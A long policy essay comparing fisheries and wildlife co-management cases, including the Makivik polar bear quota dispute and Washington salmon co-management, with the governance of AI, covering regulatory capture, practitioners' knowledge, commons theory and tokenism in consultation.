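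The results for the whales are good but incomplete. Frost and colleagues report that the average number of whales landed each year from 2007 to 2019 was 0.2 percent of the estimated stock in the Beaufort Sea, about 0.3 percent in the eastern Chukchi Sea, 1 percent in Bristol Bay and 2.05 percent in the eastern Bering Sea. The committee uses 2 percent as a cautious guideline, borrowed from the rules for whales caught accidentally in commercial fisheries. Bristol Bay's belugas have increased, and a population estimate based on skin samples agreed with the aerial surveys.

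The eastern Bering Sea figure is more concerning than its closeness to 2 percent suggests, because it excludes whales that hunters struck but lost. Some of those whales die, but nobody knows how many. The stock's trend is also unknown.

Kotzebue Sound is the committee's hardest case. Belugas there became scarce after heavy hunting in the early 1980s, before the committee existed, and a trusted committee has not been enough to bring them back. Hunters nevertheless landed 151 in 2007, without a population estimate they could use to judge whether that was safe. An elder from the village of Buckland later said of the original decline, "we saw things happening to belugas but we didn't really notice them." Elders and hunters began meeting in 2015 and drafted a recovery plan the next year.

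It also operated under unusually easy conditions. Members faced no crisis, so they could take about five years to revise their first management plan and about five more to negotiate an agreement with the federal government. They regulated their own hunt rather than asking a minister to restrict someone else's business. From 1992, they could also count on roughly $200,000 a year.

That last advantage weakened after 2011, when the committee had to start competing for federal money. Its funding fell by about a quarter, and its proposals grew from about ten pages to about 75. Outside reviewers recommended scrapping the newsletter, which the delegates considered a top priority, and cutting the number of delegates from Bristol Bay. Frost and colleagues say the federal agency now behaves more like a funder than a partner. Control of the budget let outsiders influence who could come to the meetings,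 even though the hunters kept their votes.

### Local rules in Maine and Mexico

Maine's lobster fishery gives fishers a role in making rules. In the 1990s the industry and the state divided the coast into seven zones, each with a council of local fishermen, according to Mainebiz. The councils can propose certain rules, such as trap limits, for the zone's licence holders to vote on. Kara Pellowe, a conservation scientist then at the University of Maine, says the state's formal rules have moved closer over time to the informal ones that individual harbours already followed.

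Pellowe and her colleague Heather Leslie found the opposite in Loreto Bay, Mexico, where people dive for chocolate clams. Local fishers think diving on a single breath is better for the environment. But the government issues permits only for divers who breathe through a hose from a petrol-powered compressor, so the free divers are breaking the law. Pellowe says this has caused a lot of distrust in fisheries management.

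Fishers are more likely to obey a rule that fits local practice, and such a rule can incorporate some of their knowledge without anyone having to explain that knowledge to a biologist. But someone has to notice the practice first. Pellowe originally went to Mexico to study the clam's biology. She spent one to three months a year there for five years, diving with fishers and helping them clean their catch, and only gradually came to understand the conflict over permits.

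She argues that Maine's approach "doesn't necessarily require a major restructuring of power." That is encouraging for agencies, but it may also explain why the approach is politically possible, since a state gives up little by letting a harbour limit its own traps. Maine's large lobster catches don't prove that the zones work, because warmer water and a shortage of cod, which eat young lobsters, probably increased the catches too.

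### Success without much local knowledge

Co-management can help a fishery even if its users start out knowing little about managing one. Gutiérrez gives the example of San Salvador, a Philippine island settled mostly by mainland farmers who had no clear tradition of fisheries management. Fishing was open to everyone, and by the 1980s the grounds were badly damaged. From 1989 the villagers and the local government set up marine reserves, defined who had rights to fish, and enforced the rules vigorously. By his account the fishery began to recover. The villagers seem to have contributed mainly their willingness to support and police the rules.

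A study from the Brazilian Amazon comes closer to isolating the value of local knowledge. Communities there work with the government to decide which lakes to protect for the pirarucu, a very large freshwater fish that moves between lakes. In *Local knowledge enhances the sustainability of interconnected fisheries*, Emer, Lurgi Rivera and colleagues (2026) used a computer model of 13 protected and 18 unprotected lakes to compare the existing plan, which draws on local knowledge, with six alternatives. Selecting lakes by how many pirarucu each could support worked best, and the existing plan did almost as well.

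This is a simulation, so its results depend on how well the model represents the fish and the people catching them. It does compare the communities' choices with an alternative, which the 130-fishery study could not do. Local knowledge may be a good substitute when nobody can afford a biological survey. But for the pirarucu, having somebody protect a lake mattered more than whose knowledge had selected it. Under every plan, the protected lakes held more fish, while the unprotected ones faced collapse.

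## Who decides when local knowledge and science conflict?

When hunters and biologists disagree, a government minister usually has the final word, even over a board whose founding treaty makes it the main decision-maker. In a 2021 case about polar bears off northern Quebec, a Canadian court upheld a minister's power to overrule such a board, but ruled that officials must tell the board their real reasons. Treaty tribes in Washington State have a stronger position because they and the state each regulate their own fishers, and neither may do anything that affects the other's management without first trying to reach agreement.

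### The five degrees of co-management

Researchers usually classify co-management by who makes the decisions. *Fisheries co-management* (Sen and Nielsen, 1996) reviewed 22 case studies from rich and poor countries and proposed five degrees of co-management.

| Degree | How government and users deal with each other | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Officials tell users what they have decided, with little discussion | Government |
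| Consultative | Officials ask for users' views first | Government |
| Cooperative | Officials and users work as equals | Both together |
| Advisory | Users tell government what they have decided, and it endorses the decision | Users, with government approval |
| Informative | Government hands over responsibility, and users report their decisions | Users |

In *Management and co-management options for small-scale fisheries in the Mediterranean*, Gutiérrez does not regard the first two as true co-management. The name of the fourth, "advisory", is confusing because most people would call a committee advisory if officials could ignore it. The Ruby Range committee and the caribou board were advisory in that everyday sense, but they count as consultative in this scheme.

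One arrangement can also share power to different degrees for different tasks. On the Alaska Beluga Whale Committee, for example, scientists and officials vote with hunters on most matters, but only hunters vote on hunting.

The scheme is least helpful in a dispute. Two equal partners may agree for years, but the term "cooperative" doesn't specify what happens when they can't. A government that usually endorses the users' decisions may still refuse one. To find out who decides, an observer has to look at a case where the two sides disagreed.

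In Africa, governments have usually prevailed. *A decade of fisheries co-management in Africa* (Hara and Nielsen, 2002) found that governments kept legal authority in almost all the arrangements it examined. Officials largely kept the existing rules on net sizes and closed seasons, usually ignored suggestions that seemed to go against conservation, and hoped that fishers would help enforce the rules.

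### A board with "sole authority"

The Nunavik Inuit of northern Quebec have much stronger rights on paper. Their treaty with Canada came into force in 2008 and has constitutional protection. It created a wildlife board for the surrounding sea, and the board's dispute with a federal minister led to the case *Makivik v. Canada*. In the appeal ruling, Judge Laskin (2021) sets out the treaty's terms and the history of the dispute.

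The board has seven members. Makivik Corporation, which represents the Nunavik Inuit, appoints three. Federal ministers appoint two, and a minister from the neighbouring territory of Nunavut appoints one. A federal and a Nunavut minister jointly choose the chairperson from candidates the other members nominate.

Under the treaty, the board has "sole authority" to set the total allowable take, the number of animals that hunters may legally kill. It has the same authority over other limits on hunting, such as rules about the sex of the animals. But the treaty also gives government "ultimate responsibility" for wildlife. Neither the board nor the minister may restrict Inuit hunting more than conservation requires.

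The treaty fits these provisions together through a procedure with two rounds:

1. The board sends the minister a confidential first decision. The minister must accept it or reject it with written reasons, and cannot change it.
2. After a rejection, the board reconsiders in light of those reasons and sends a final decision, which it may publish. The minister can then accept, reject or change it, giving written reasons for a rejection or change.

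"Sole authority" therefore means that the minister has to wait for the board to decide twice before substituting a different number.

### From 28 bears to 23

In January 2012, after a sharp rise in the 2010-2011 harvest, the federal environment minister asked the board to set polar bear quotas. The board started with Southern Hudson Bay bears, which Cree and Inuit from Nunavut also hunt. It waited for an aerial survey and held a three-day hearing in the village of Inukjuak in February 2014. It then decided it needed more information from hunters, so it commissioned interviews with elders, hunters and local officials in three communities. Only a seven-page table summarising the results was ready in time for the decisions that followed.

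The board set the quota at 28 bears a year, at the low end of its estimates of past hunting. It reasoned that the population had stayed fairly stable while people hunted at that level. Some scientific data suggested that the bears' condition had worsened, but Inuit had not observed this.

The deputy minister, acting for the minister during an election, rejected the decision. He wrote that a quota of 28 was probably unsustainable, that hunters should not remove more than 4.5 percent of the population, and that they should take two males for every female. The board kept its quota. It also rejected the two-to-one rule because it believed the rule went against Inuit values and was likely to remove the fittest breeders. Kluane elders had made a similar argument about old rams. In October 2016 the minister cut the quota to 23 and imposed the two-to-one rule.

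In September 2014, while the board was still at work, the federal minister called a meeting at which the hunting groups accepted a voluntary cap of 45 bears a season for two seasons. Nunavik Inuit got 22 of these, Nunavut Inuit 20, and the Cree of Ontario and Quebec three. The 2016 quota of 23 included one bear for the Cree, which left Nunavik Inuit with the same 22 they had accepted as a temporary measure. The side agreement was expressly "without prejudice" to decisions under the treaty, and a Makivik vice-president testified to a sense of betrayal when federal officials argued that the board had to take the agreement into account.

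The removal rates in the case cover everyone who hunts these bears, so they can't be calculated from the 23 alone. In the minister's analysis, the combined harvest was close to 4.5 percent of the population, while the trial judge put it at 4.7 percent. There was evidence that the minister would have chosen the lower rate without the Inuit knowledge. If so, that knowledge raised the harvest by only two bears for every 1,000 in the population.

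### The doubts that the board never heard

Makivik learned what officials thought of the Inuit evidence only after it went to court and the government disclosed its file. In a memorandum to the minister, officials had complained that the material omitted how many people the researchers had interviewed and how large an area the observations covered. The officials could not tell whether everyone with relevant knowledge agreed, or where the findings applied.

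These were fair questions, because a report that bears look healthy is stronger evidence if it comes from forty hunters along a whole coast than from four in one village. The board had commissioned the interviews, so it could probably have answered them long before the full study appeared in May 2018. But the deputy minister's letter did not mention the Inuit evidence, and the board used its one chance to reconsider without knowing what officials thought was wrong with that evidence.

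Much the same happened with the other hunting rules. The board's first decision contained nine of them, and the deputy minister objected to none, so the board kept them all. Officials raised their concerns only after the final decision. The minister then rejected or changed four of the rules.

### What the court decided

The trial judge dismissed Makivik's case in 2019. The Indigenous Law Centre's *Makivik Corporation v Canada (Minister of Environment and Climate Change)* notes that the temporary nature of the minister's decision was a major factor, since she had offered to reconsider it when new evidence arrived.

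Three appeal judges unanimously disagreed, holding that hiding the doubts had breached the honour of the Crown, a constitutional principle that requires the Canadian state to deal honourably with Indigenous peoples. Laskin reasoned that the first set of written reasons must be the real ones because the board has to reconsider in light of them, and it can't answer an objection it has never heard. The board can't respond after the minister's final decision, but Laskin held that the reasons for that decision must be real too, because they show people that their arguments were considered and protect against arbitrary decisions. The failure to object to the hunting rules in the first round was another breach.

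The duty is narrower than Makivik wanted, because officials do not have to discuss their concerns with the board as they arise, outside the two rounds. It is also hard to enforce. The board learned of the doubts only through a lawsuit, and a more careful official might have kept them out of the file. Still, a duty to give real reasons is a light burden, and any body that makes the final decision, including an AI regulator, could accept it without giving up any power.

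The government won on the other main question. The board and the Grand Council of the Crees argued that a minister could overrule the board only if its decision was unreasonable or unlawful, but Laskin found no such limit in the treaty. The treaty does limit ministers on one other type of decision, about how many animals Inuit need, which they can reject only if the evidence doesn't support it. Laskin inferred from this that the negotiators had not meant a similar limit to apply to quotas.

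Makivik also argued that the minister had failed to integrate Inuit knowledge with science, as the treaty requires. It said she had to "meld" the two into a new whole, not just consider the Inuit evidence. The court disagreed, reasoning that the board and the minister had each reviewed both kinds of evidence and then made a judgement, so if the board had integrated them, the minister had too.

The court treated this largely as a question of fact, and judges rarely overrule an official's assessment of facts. But Laskin did not defer to the minister on what the treaty means, because deferring to one partner would contradict an equal partnership. Inuit can therefore challenge a minister's interpretation of the treaty as equals, but they have little hope of overturning her assessment of the evidence.

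The quota of 23 stood because Makivik had dropped its request to cancel it and asked only for declarations. Makivvik (2021), as the corporation now spells its name, called the ruling an important victory but said it was still concerned about whether Inuit knowledge would be meaningfully integrated. The ruling did not settle whether 23 or 28 was the better number. The higher survey estimate of 2021 doesn't settle it either, because some of the bears may have moved in from Western Hudson Bay.

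### No formula for conflicting evidence

During the appeal, the judges asked Makivik's lawyers what a decision-maker should do if Inuit knowledge and science conflict. The lawyers said the question was difficult and the answer would depend on the circumstances. Kaitlin Breton-Honeyman, the board's director of wildlife management, had testified that the board had no formal guidelines or protocol for such conflicts and that each had to be considered separately. Laskin also quotes Daniel Dylan's article on the similar system in Nunavut, which has "no formula or algorithm" for combining the two. These statements gave the court another reason not to fault the minister.

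An agency has to examine how each side came to know what it claims, so it can't rely on a fixed weighting of science and local knowledge. The lawyer for the Cree suggested giving the two equal weight. If a survey supported a quota of 20 and hunters' accounts supported 30, equal weight would produce 25, whatever the quality of either source. But the 1977 bowhead count deserved less than half the weight because it missed the whales under the ice. Sightings of hungry bears near a town also deserve less than half if the question is how many bears there are.

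Without a formula, much depends on how the agency handles uncertainty. Officials told the minister that the conflict over the bears' condition was itself "a source of uncertainty that supports a cautious approach", and the court accepted that she could be cautious. But if hunters contradict a pessimistic survey without fully persuading officials, their evidence adds to the uncertainty, which becomes a reason for a lower quota.

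In the Ruby Range, uncertainty had the opposite effect. Officials were unsure how many sheep there had once been, and they left hunting without a binding limit. Officials decided against both the elders there, who wanted less hunting, and the Inuit, who wanted more. The two cases involved different governments and animals, so they don't prove that officials use doubt to get the result they already prefer. An agency could reduce that suspicion by announcing, before it hears any evidence, which way it will lean if the evidence conflicts and what would change its mind.

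### Should a public official have the last word?

The best argument for a public decision-maker is that a quota often affects people whom the local board doesn't represent. Several peoples hunt the Southern Hudson Bay bears, and if each had binding authority over its own quota, together they could kill too many bears even if every quota looked reasonable on its own. Federal officials also worried that a high quota could lead other countries to restrict the trade in polar bear hides, which would cost Inuit elsewhere money. Local users can also misjudge animal numbers or have a stake in the answer. Hara and Nielsen report that African fishers tend to put short-term income ahead of conservation because they are so poor.

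Some mistakes are also harder to reverse than others. If the right quota is 23 bears a year and hunters take 28, they will have killed 50 too many after ten years, and polar bears breed slowly. If the right quota is 28 and the minister allows only 23, hunters lose 50 bears over the same period, but a later minister can raise the quota. This favours caution, although temporary restrictions tend to last, as they did for Newfoundland's cod fishers.

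However, a public decision-maker may not follow the science. Newfoundland's cod collapsed after a minister set the catch far above what government scientists advised, and the Yukon government was unwilling to restrict the outfitters. Ministers are under pressure from industries, voters and foreign governments, any of which may influence them more than biologists or hunters do.

Binding local authority would also change how officials behave. Because the minister could change the quota of 28, her officials had little need to persuade the board that its evidence was weak. If she had lacked that power, they would have had to make the case, and they could hardly have done so while keeping their doubts secret. Local people also have more reason to gather careful evidence if they expect decisions to depend on it.

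The case for binding authority is strongest where the animals stay in one place and the people who make the decisions live with the consequences of their mistakes, as with Chile's sea snails. It is much weaker for polar bears or offshore cod. Where a minister does need the last word, a sensible compromise is the test the board proposed, under which the minister could overrule a decision only if it was unreasonable or unlawful. Negotiators could write that test into another treaty, although the court could not read it into the Nunavik one.

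### Equal legal standing in Washington State

The tribes of western Washington don't depend on a minister's approval in the same way. CRITFC (2024), a fisheries organisation of four Columbia River tribes, explains that Judge George Boldt's 1974 decision was based on treaties from the 1850s, in which the tribes kept the right to fish "in common with" settlers. Boldt used the minutes of the negotiations to determine how the United States had explained this phrase to the tribes, and concluded that it meant equal sharing. Twenty treaty tribes and the state now manage salmon jointly under the court's continuing jurisdiction, according to NOAA Fisheries.

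Besides dividing the fish, the Washington court appointed a fisheries scientist, Richard Whitney, as its own adviser and set up a Fisheries Advisory Board (U.S. District Court, *United States v. State of Washington*, 1978). It thus equipped itself to understand the biological evidence, whereas the appeal judges in the Nunavik case refused to reweigh such evidence.

The parties later agreed on detailed procedures for Puget Sound, the large inlet on which Seattle stands. Under the *Puget Sound Salmon Management Plan* (Puget Sound treaty tribes and Washington Department of Fisheries, 1985), they agree each year on how many salmon must escape the nets to spawn. They jointly write reports that forecast the runs, explain the methods and state how much confidence the forecasts deserve. The reports must also identify disagreements, so it would be harder to justify leaving a doubt unspoken, as happened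 in the Makivik case. If the parties miss the annual deadlines for changing the plan, it continues unchanged for another year, which helps whichever side prefers the existing rules.

The U.S. District Court's *Stipulation and Order Concerning Co-Management and Mass Marking* (1997) sets out what happens if the state or the tribes want to do something the other side opposes. It settled a dispute over clipping a fin from young hatchery coho salmon so that fishers could tell them from wild fish and keep only the marked ones. The state and the tribes have independent authority, but before acting in a way that affects another party's fisheries, each must give written notice in time for the other to object. Senior representatives then try to settle any dispute, and if they fail, either side can go to court. Under the accompanying plan, nobody could mark a disputed group of fish until the parties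 had resolved the dispute, and the state agreed to cover the tribes' reasonable extra costs.

This is "cooperative" management in Sen and Nielsen's terms, with a judge available if cooperation fails. It came under severe strain in 2016, when forecasts showed very few coho returning. In MyNorthwest's *Relations between Washington tribes, state and fishermen reach historic low point* (2016), the state's fisheries director, Jim Unsworth, said he had walked away from the talks because the tribes wanted recreational fishers to give up essentially all coho fishing in Puget Sound. Northwest Treaty Tribes' *Tribes, State Unable to Reach Agreement on Puget Sound Fisheries* reports that each side then decided to seek its own federal permit. The Endangered Species Act gives the federal government a role, so even here the two partners don't have complete control.

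According to Associated Press' *Anglers protest Puget Sound salmon fishing shutdown* (2016), this was the first such failure since the two sides began negotiating in 1984. Sport and non-tribal commercial fishing for salmon stopped, while the tribes could go ahead with some of their fisheries. WDFW's *Salmon seasons set for Puget Sound* (2016) announced that the state and tribes had reached a deal on 26 May, after several more weeks of talks. One breakdown in 32 years is a good record for partners who began as opponents in court. But the closure fell harder on the state's fishers, which probably gave the state more reason to settle and so less bargaining power, despite the two sides' equal legal standing.

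The tribes can also influence the terms of the debate. When the state's wildlife commission worked on a policy defining "conservation", nearly all the tribes expressed "severe concerns", arguing that the court case had already defined the word and that the state should have involved them as sovereign governments. Northwest Sportsman's *The Changing Face of Boldt on Decision's 50th Anniversary* reports that this sharply reined in the commission, and suggests that no number of comments from hunters and anglers could have done the same. Kluane elders had objected just as seriously to the full curl rule, but they had no comparable legal standing.

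The Washington case is much weaker evidence about local knowledge than about power. The tribes' authority comes from treaties, so they don't have to prove that they know more about salmon than the state does. But Boldt required them to show that they could manage fisheries competently, and they built up their own scientific staff. The 1985 plan requires reports on forecasts, harvest levels and spawning targets, which biologists on both sides can calculate. An elder's knowledge of a river may still strongly influence what a tribe asks for, without state biologists first having to accept it as evidence.

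## Does the comparison with fisheries hold for AI?

Lessons from fisheries are most useful for AI where people have worked for years in one setting, such as a hospital ward or a school, and can tell when an AI system gets something wrong. They are much less useful for rare disasters that nobody has witnessed. A more basic problem with the comparison is that no single group in AI corresponds to the fishers.

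### Who is the fisher?

Fishers know the fish, depend on them for a living and have to obey the catch limit, so officials who meet with them reach the experts, the people affected and the people being regulated all at once. In AI these are mostly different people. Engineers at a laboratory know how they trained a model, and a regulator would restrict their employer. Nurses, teachers and programmers who use the model know how it behaves in their work. Patients and job applicants live with the results, often without seeing the software.

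The closest precedent for AI laboratory staff is the outfitter in the Ruby Range, whose guides had a useful count of the sheep and whose business would have suffered from a hunting limit. An oversight body should listen to people in this position, but it should check what they report and not let them make the decision.

The danger is regulatory capture, in which the companies that an agency regulates come to shape its rules in their favour. This can happen without corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators who know much less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

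One suspected route to regulatory capture is "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that written comments alone lead to capture.

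The study did not cover private meetings, though, and its method left out most of what a practitioner would send. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments as too short to have much substance, and individuals had written about 80 percent of those. They would have dropped a teacher's one-paragraph account of how a chatbot misled her class. A longer account would have counted as evidence only if she cited a source.

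An engineer may also disagree with the company and have a lot to lose by saying so. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined well-known cases from other industries. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. The sample contains only people who spoke up, so it can't show how many kept quiet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing law generally protects whistleblowers better in the public sector, while private companies build most of the large models.

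Legal protection helps people reveal secrets, but an outsider can pick up an engineer's sense that a training run is going wrong only through long contact, which also makes capture more likely. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that government institutes can work with companies more easily if other agencies do the regulating, but that keeping expertise and regulatory power together also has benefits. Embedded assessors, who have continuing access inside a company, face the same tension.

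Professional users are more like Newfoundland's inshore cod fishers, who saw real changes in their own catches but could not see the whole stock. The fishers' reports were most useful when someone compared them with other evidence, and the same is true of a nurse's report that an alarm misfires. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, report very high compliance in Maine's lobster fishery, where fishers strongly influenced the rules. This benefit of co-management largely disappears with AI, because a nurse's agreement with a rule does not make a software company follow it.

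For the people whom AI affects, the fisheries record is more useful for understanding authority than information. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes a scheduling system at Amazon that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The shifts complied with company policy but didn't account for transport or family obligations. Absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. The workers could tell that the shifts were unworkable without understanding the software, but like the Kluane elders, they needed a way to get the decision changed.

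An oversight body that invites "practitioners" should therefore say which of these groups it means. A panel of laboratory engineers could be expert and well run and still include nobody the system might harm.

### How local knowledge forms

Hunters and fishers learned about animals under conditions that only partly hold for AI. They watched one place for a long time, found out when they were wrong, and shared an interest in the animals' survival. Some also had rights that obliged officials to deal with them.

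The biggest difference is how long experience stays useful. Some Kluane elders could remember the sheep of the 1920s, but AI companies often replace a model within months, and the new one may have different faults. If a nurse needed six months to learn a tool's weak points and the supplier changed the model every nine, she would have only three months of well-informed use with each model. General impressions of AI also go out of date, given how quickly models improved on OpenAI's GDPval tests during 2025.

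Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, explains that people can learn to manage a local forest or fishery from experience because the resource recovers within human memory and behaves in much the same way throughout. Dietz and colleagues add that local arrangements have lasted for centuries in stable communities but often fail when change is rapid.

However, much of what practitioners know is about their own work rather than the model. A nurse who knows that a routine procedure sets off the sepsis alarm has learned something about her patients, and if the alarm is replaced, she can check whether the same procedure sets off the new one. Harbour pilots also have to keep up with change, and they keep track of shifting sandbars by going out every day.

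Knowledge of a language lasts longer still. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes how Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori organisation in New Zealand, collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days. It trained its own model on the recordings to help revive the Māori language. Fluent speakers who can hear that a sentence is wrong will be just as useful for judging later models.

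This reply is limited because AI can also change the work. If software drafts all the notes on a ward, nurses who train there in ten years may not know what good notes looked like without it. Their sense of what is normal would have shifted, as it did among the young fishers in the Gulf of California.

Jobs differ in how quickly, and how often, people learn whether their judgments were right. A hunter who misjudges the ice finds out at once. A programmer usually learns within minutes that AI-written code doesn't run, though a security flaw may stay hidden much longer. A radiologist may wait a year or more to learn that a scan contained a cancer, and a recruiter seldom learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. An overseer should therefore give more weight to a programmer's view of whether a coding tool works than to a recruiter's view of a screening tool, even if the recruiter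 has used it for longer.

People involved with AI have some shared stakes, but weaker ones than fishers do. Stern observes that in a local fishery the people with a reason to take more fish also suffer if the stock declines. A hospital, however, may save money with a cheaper tool while a patient is harmed by a missed diagnosis. Professionals still have something to lose, since patients can sue a radiologist and a nurse has to face the family. Fishers were not always united either, as the conflict between Newfoundland's trawlers and its inshore boats showed.

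Few AI users have rights that give them bargaining power. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that people who live inside AI companies' ecosystems have "no exit and no voice". The claim is too strong for a hospital, which can cancel a contract, but close to the truth for many patients and job applicants. Users are also scattered, so two nurses with the same complaint may work in different countries and never hear of each other.

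Trade unions, professional bodies and tribal governments can already speak for some workplaces and peoples. Te Hiku Media wrote a licence to prevent others from using its data against the community. *Exploring Multimodal Foundation AI and Expert-in-the-Loop for Sustainable Management of Wild Salmon* (2025) describes a project to build salmon-monitoring AI with Indigenous communities around the North Pacific and strengthen their role as decision-makers. It notes that such joint development has been rare.

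Most of these institutions can control only one workplace or one collection of data. They have little say over a general-purpose model that a company trains elsewhere, just as Newfoundland's inshore fishers had little say over the trawlers.

### Is AI a shared resource?

Some scholars apply Elinor Ostrom's theory of the commons to AI directly. The theory concerns common-pool resources, which have two properties: keeping people out is costly, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. A fishery has both. Ostrom compared shared resources that communities had managed successfully with others that had failed, and drew out eight principles:

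1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is related to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase.
6. Disputes are quick and cheap to settle.
7. Government respects the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small bodies work within bigger ones.

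*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses these eight principles to classify projects in which a community runs some part of AI for itself. It divides AI into five layers: data, computing hardware, models, knowledge and evaluation (which includes benchmarks), and energy. It identifies ten recurring types of institution, from data cooperatives to public computing programmes, and rates the maturity of each of the 40 combinations of layer and principle on a four-point scale. Data is the most developed layer. The weakest areas are energy and graduated penalties, since many projects can punish a member only by expulsion. The ratings are one scholar's judgement, "a map, not a measurement", so they don't show that community-run AI works better.

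The taxonomy treats all five layers as shared resources. Copying a file leaves the original intact, but Garrido-Merchán argues that files still need upkeep and that the labour for it can run short. This is also true of many other things, such as a public library's catalogue, so it doesn't set AI apart. Ostrom's two properties distinguish the layers better when applied more strictly.

| Layer | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Is it costly to keep people out? |
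|---|---|---|
| Energy and cooling water | Yes | Sometimes, because neighbours share a grid or a river |
| Computing hardware | Yes | No, because the owner can refuse access |
| Data | Not directly, but misuse can lead people to withdraw it | Yes, once it is openly online |
| Models | No | Only after the developer releases the model for download |
| Benchmarks | Yes, if developers train on the questions | Yes, once the questions are public |

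By this test, public benchmarks are more like a fishery than anything else an evaluator uses. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well by recalling the answers. Each developer may gain by training on the questions, but the benchmark then becomes useless to everyone. Keeping some questions secret works like closing part of a fishing ground. Upkeep is also a problem. Garrido-Merchán notes that the well-funded organisations that benefit most from shared benchmarks contribute least to maintaining them.

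AI models themselves fit the comparison with fisheries poorly. People worry that someone will use a dangerous model to hurt others, not that use will deplete it, so the problem is closer to pollution than to overfishing. Stern thinks most of Ostrom's principles can help limit the risks of new technologies, but drops the one about clear boundaries. Stern also wants monitors to be independent of the largest users of a global resource, because those users know the most about their own activities and have a reason to underreport them. The same concern applies to laboratories that test their own models.

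A group of hospitals can come closer to co-managing a model through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' records and shares only the changes to the model, so the records stay at the hospital. Garrido-Merchán points out that the members' influence depends on whether they help decide what the model is for or merely join a project that a coordinator has designed. Public computing programmes have a similar weakness, because officials rather than users decide who gets computing time.

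Harré proposes AI versions of all eight principles and treats Maine's lobster fishery as empirical support for them. But he explains that lobster territories arose because lobsters stay in one place and fishers catch them in traps. Anyone who has downloaded a model can send a copy across the world, so a local group cannot defend a territory in the same way.

Arrangements that work in one fishery don't even work reliably in others. *Context matters* (University of Rhode Island, 2026) reports on research into 20 commercially important species in Baja California Sur, Mexico. Cooperatives did better where the environment was more variable, particularly if they had exclusive fishing areas. Private owners who employed fishers did better where the sea was more productive and local communities were more equal. An AI regulator therefore has little reason to copy the structure of a whale committee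 or a caribou board. It has better reason to borrow narrower practices whose benefit doesn't depend on the animals, such as telling people the real objections to their evidence while they can still respond.

### Risks that nobody has observed

Local knowledge comes from things that have happened, usually many times. Some of the harms that most worry AI oversight bodies have never happened, or would come from models more capable than any now in use. One example is a person using an AI model to help make and release a virus that causes a pandemic.

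Even ordinary errors can be too rare for one workplace to notice. Suppose a tool misses a particular kind of tumour once in 20,000 scans. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year would encounter the error about once every two years and might not recognise it. A body that pooled reports from 100 such hospitals could see about 50 cases a year.

Pooling helps far less with catastrophic misuse. Someone who has seen 3,000 uses of a model without a disaster can be 95 percent confident only that disasters occur less than once in 1,000 uses. If people used the model 100 million times a day, a rate of one in ten billion would still mean a disaster about every 100 days. A nurse's experience also isn't a sample of the relevant cases, because people who want to build a weapon don't ask the model for help on her ward. Stern adds that when damage is irreversible, people get no second chance to apply what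 they have learned.

Practitioners' lack of alarm is therefore no evidence that a model is safe from this kind of misuse, so overseers have to rely more on deliberate tests of dangerous abilities. Laboratory staff may see failed attempts, which are a partial guide. People with practical skill can also improve the tests, because making a virus takes hands-on skill as well as information. An experienced virologist knows which steps beginners get wrong even with written instructions, and can judge whether a model's advice would get them past those steps.

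## How can tokenism be told from influence?

An AI company can consult a thousand people, publish their answers and then do what it had already planned. This is tokenism, which gives people a hearing but no influence over the outcome. Outsiders find it hard to spot because token and serious consultations produce much the same surveys, meetings and reports. The difference shows when participants want something the organiser doesn't.

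### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein was chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a 1960s US federal programme to rebuild poor urban neighbourhoods. Cities that wanted its funding had to give residents some access to decisions, and many did so in name only. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she argued that participation means power over the result, and ranked eight kinds by how much power citizens had.

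| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the votes on a plan, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise or hold a few seats, but officials decide | Tokenism |
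| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents about their plans | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' complaints as faults in the residents | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use residents' names to support a plan | Non-participation |

Arnstein illustrates "therapy" with the case of a Pennsylvania father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child care classes instead of investigating the hospital. A software supplier does something similar if it answers every complaint about a faulty alarm by offering nurses more training.

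Consultation can be just as empty. At a crowded meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked residents to vote on a grant proposal they had played no part in writing. The officials asked everyone who favoured a health clinic to raise their hands, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

Counting seats doesn't show whether a body has power. The Beverly and Qamanirjuaq caribou board has an Indigenous majority but can only advise, so by Arnstein's definitions it is closer to placation than to partnership.

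In Philadelphia's Model Cities programme, residents reached partnership with the city. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a meeting. The leaders threatened a public protest unless they got time to read it, then wrote their own section on participation, which the city used word for word in place of the original. The residents' organisation got five of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners. The committee had to settle any disagreement with the residents before sending a plan to the city council, although the council kept a final veto. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it.

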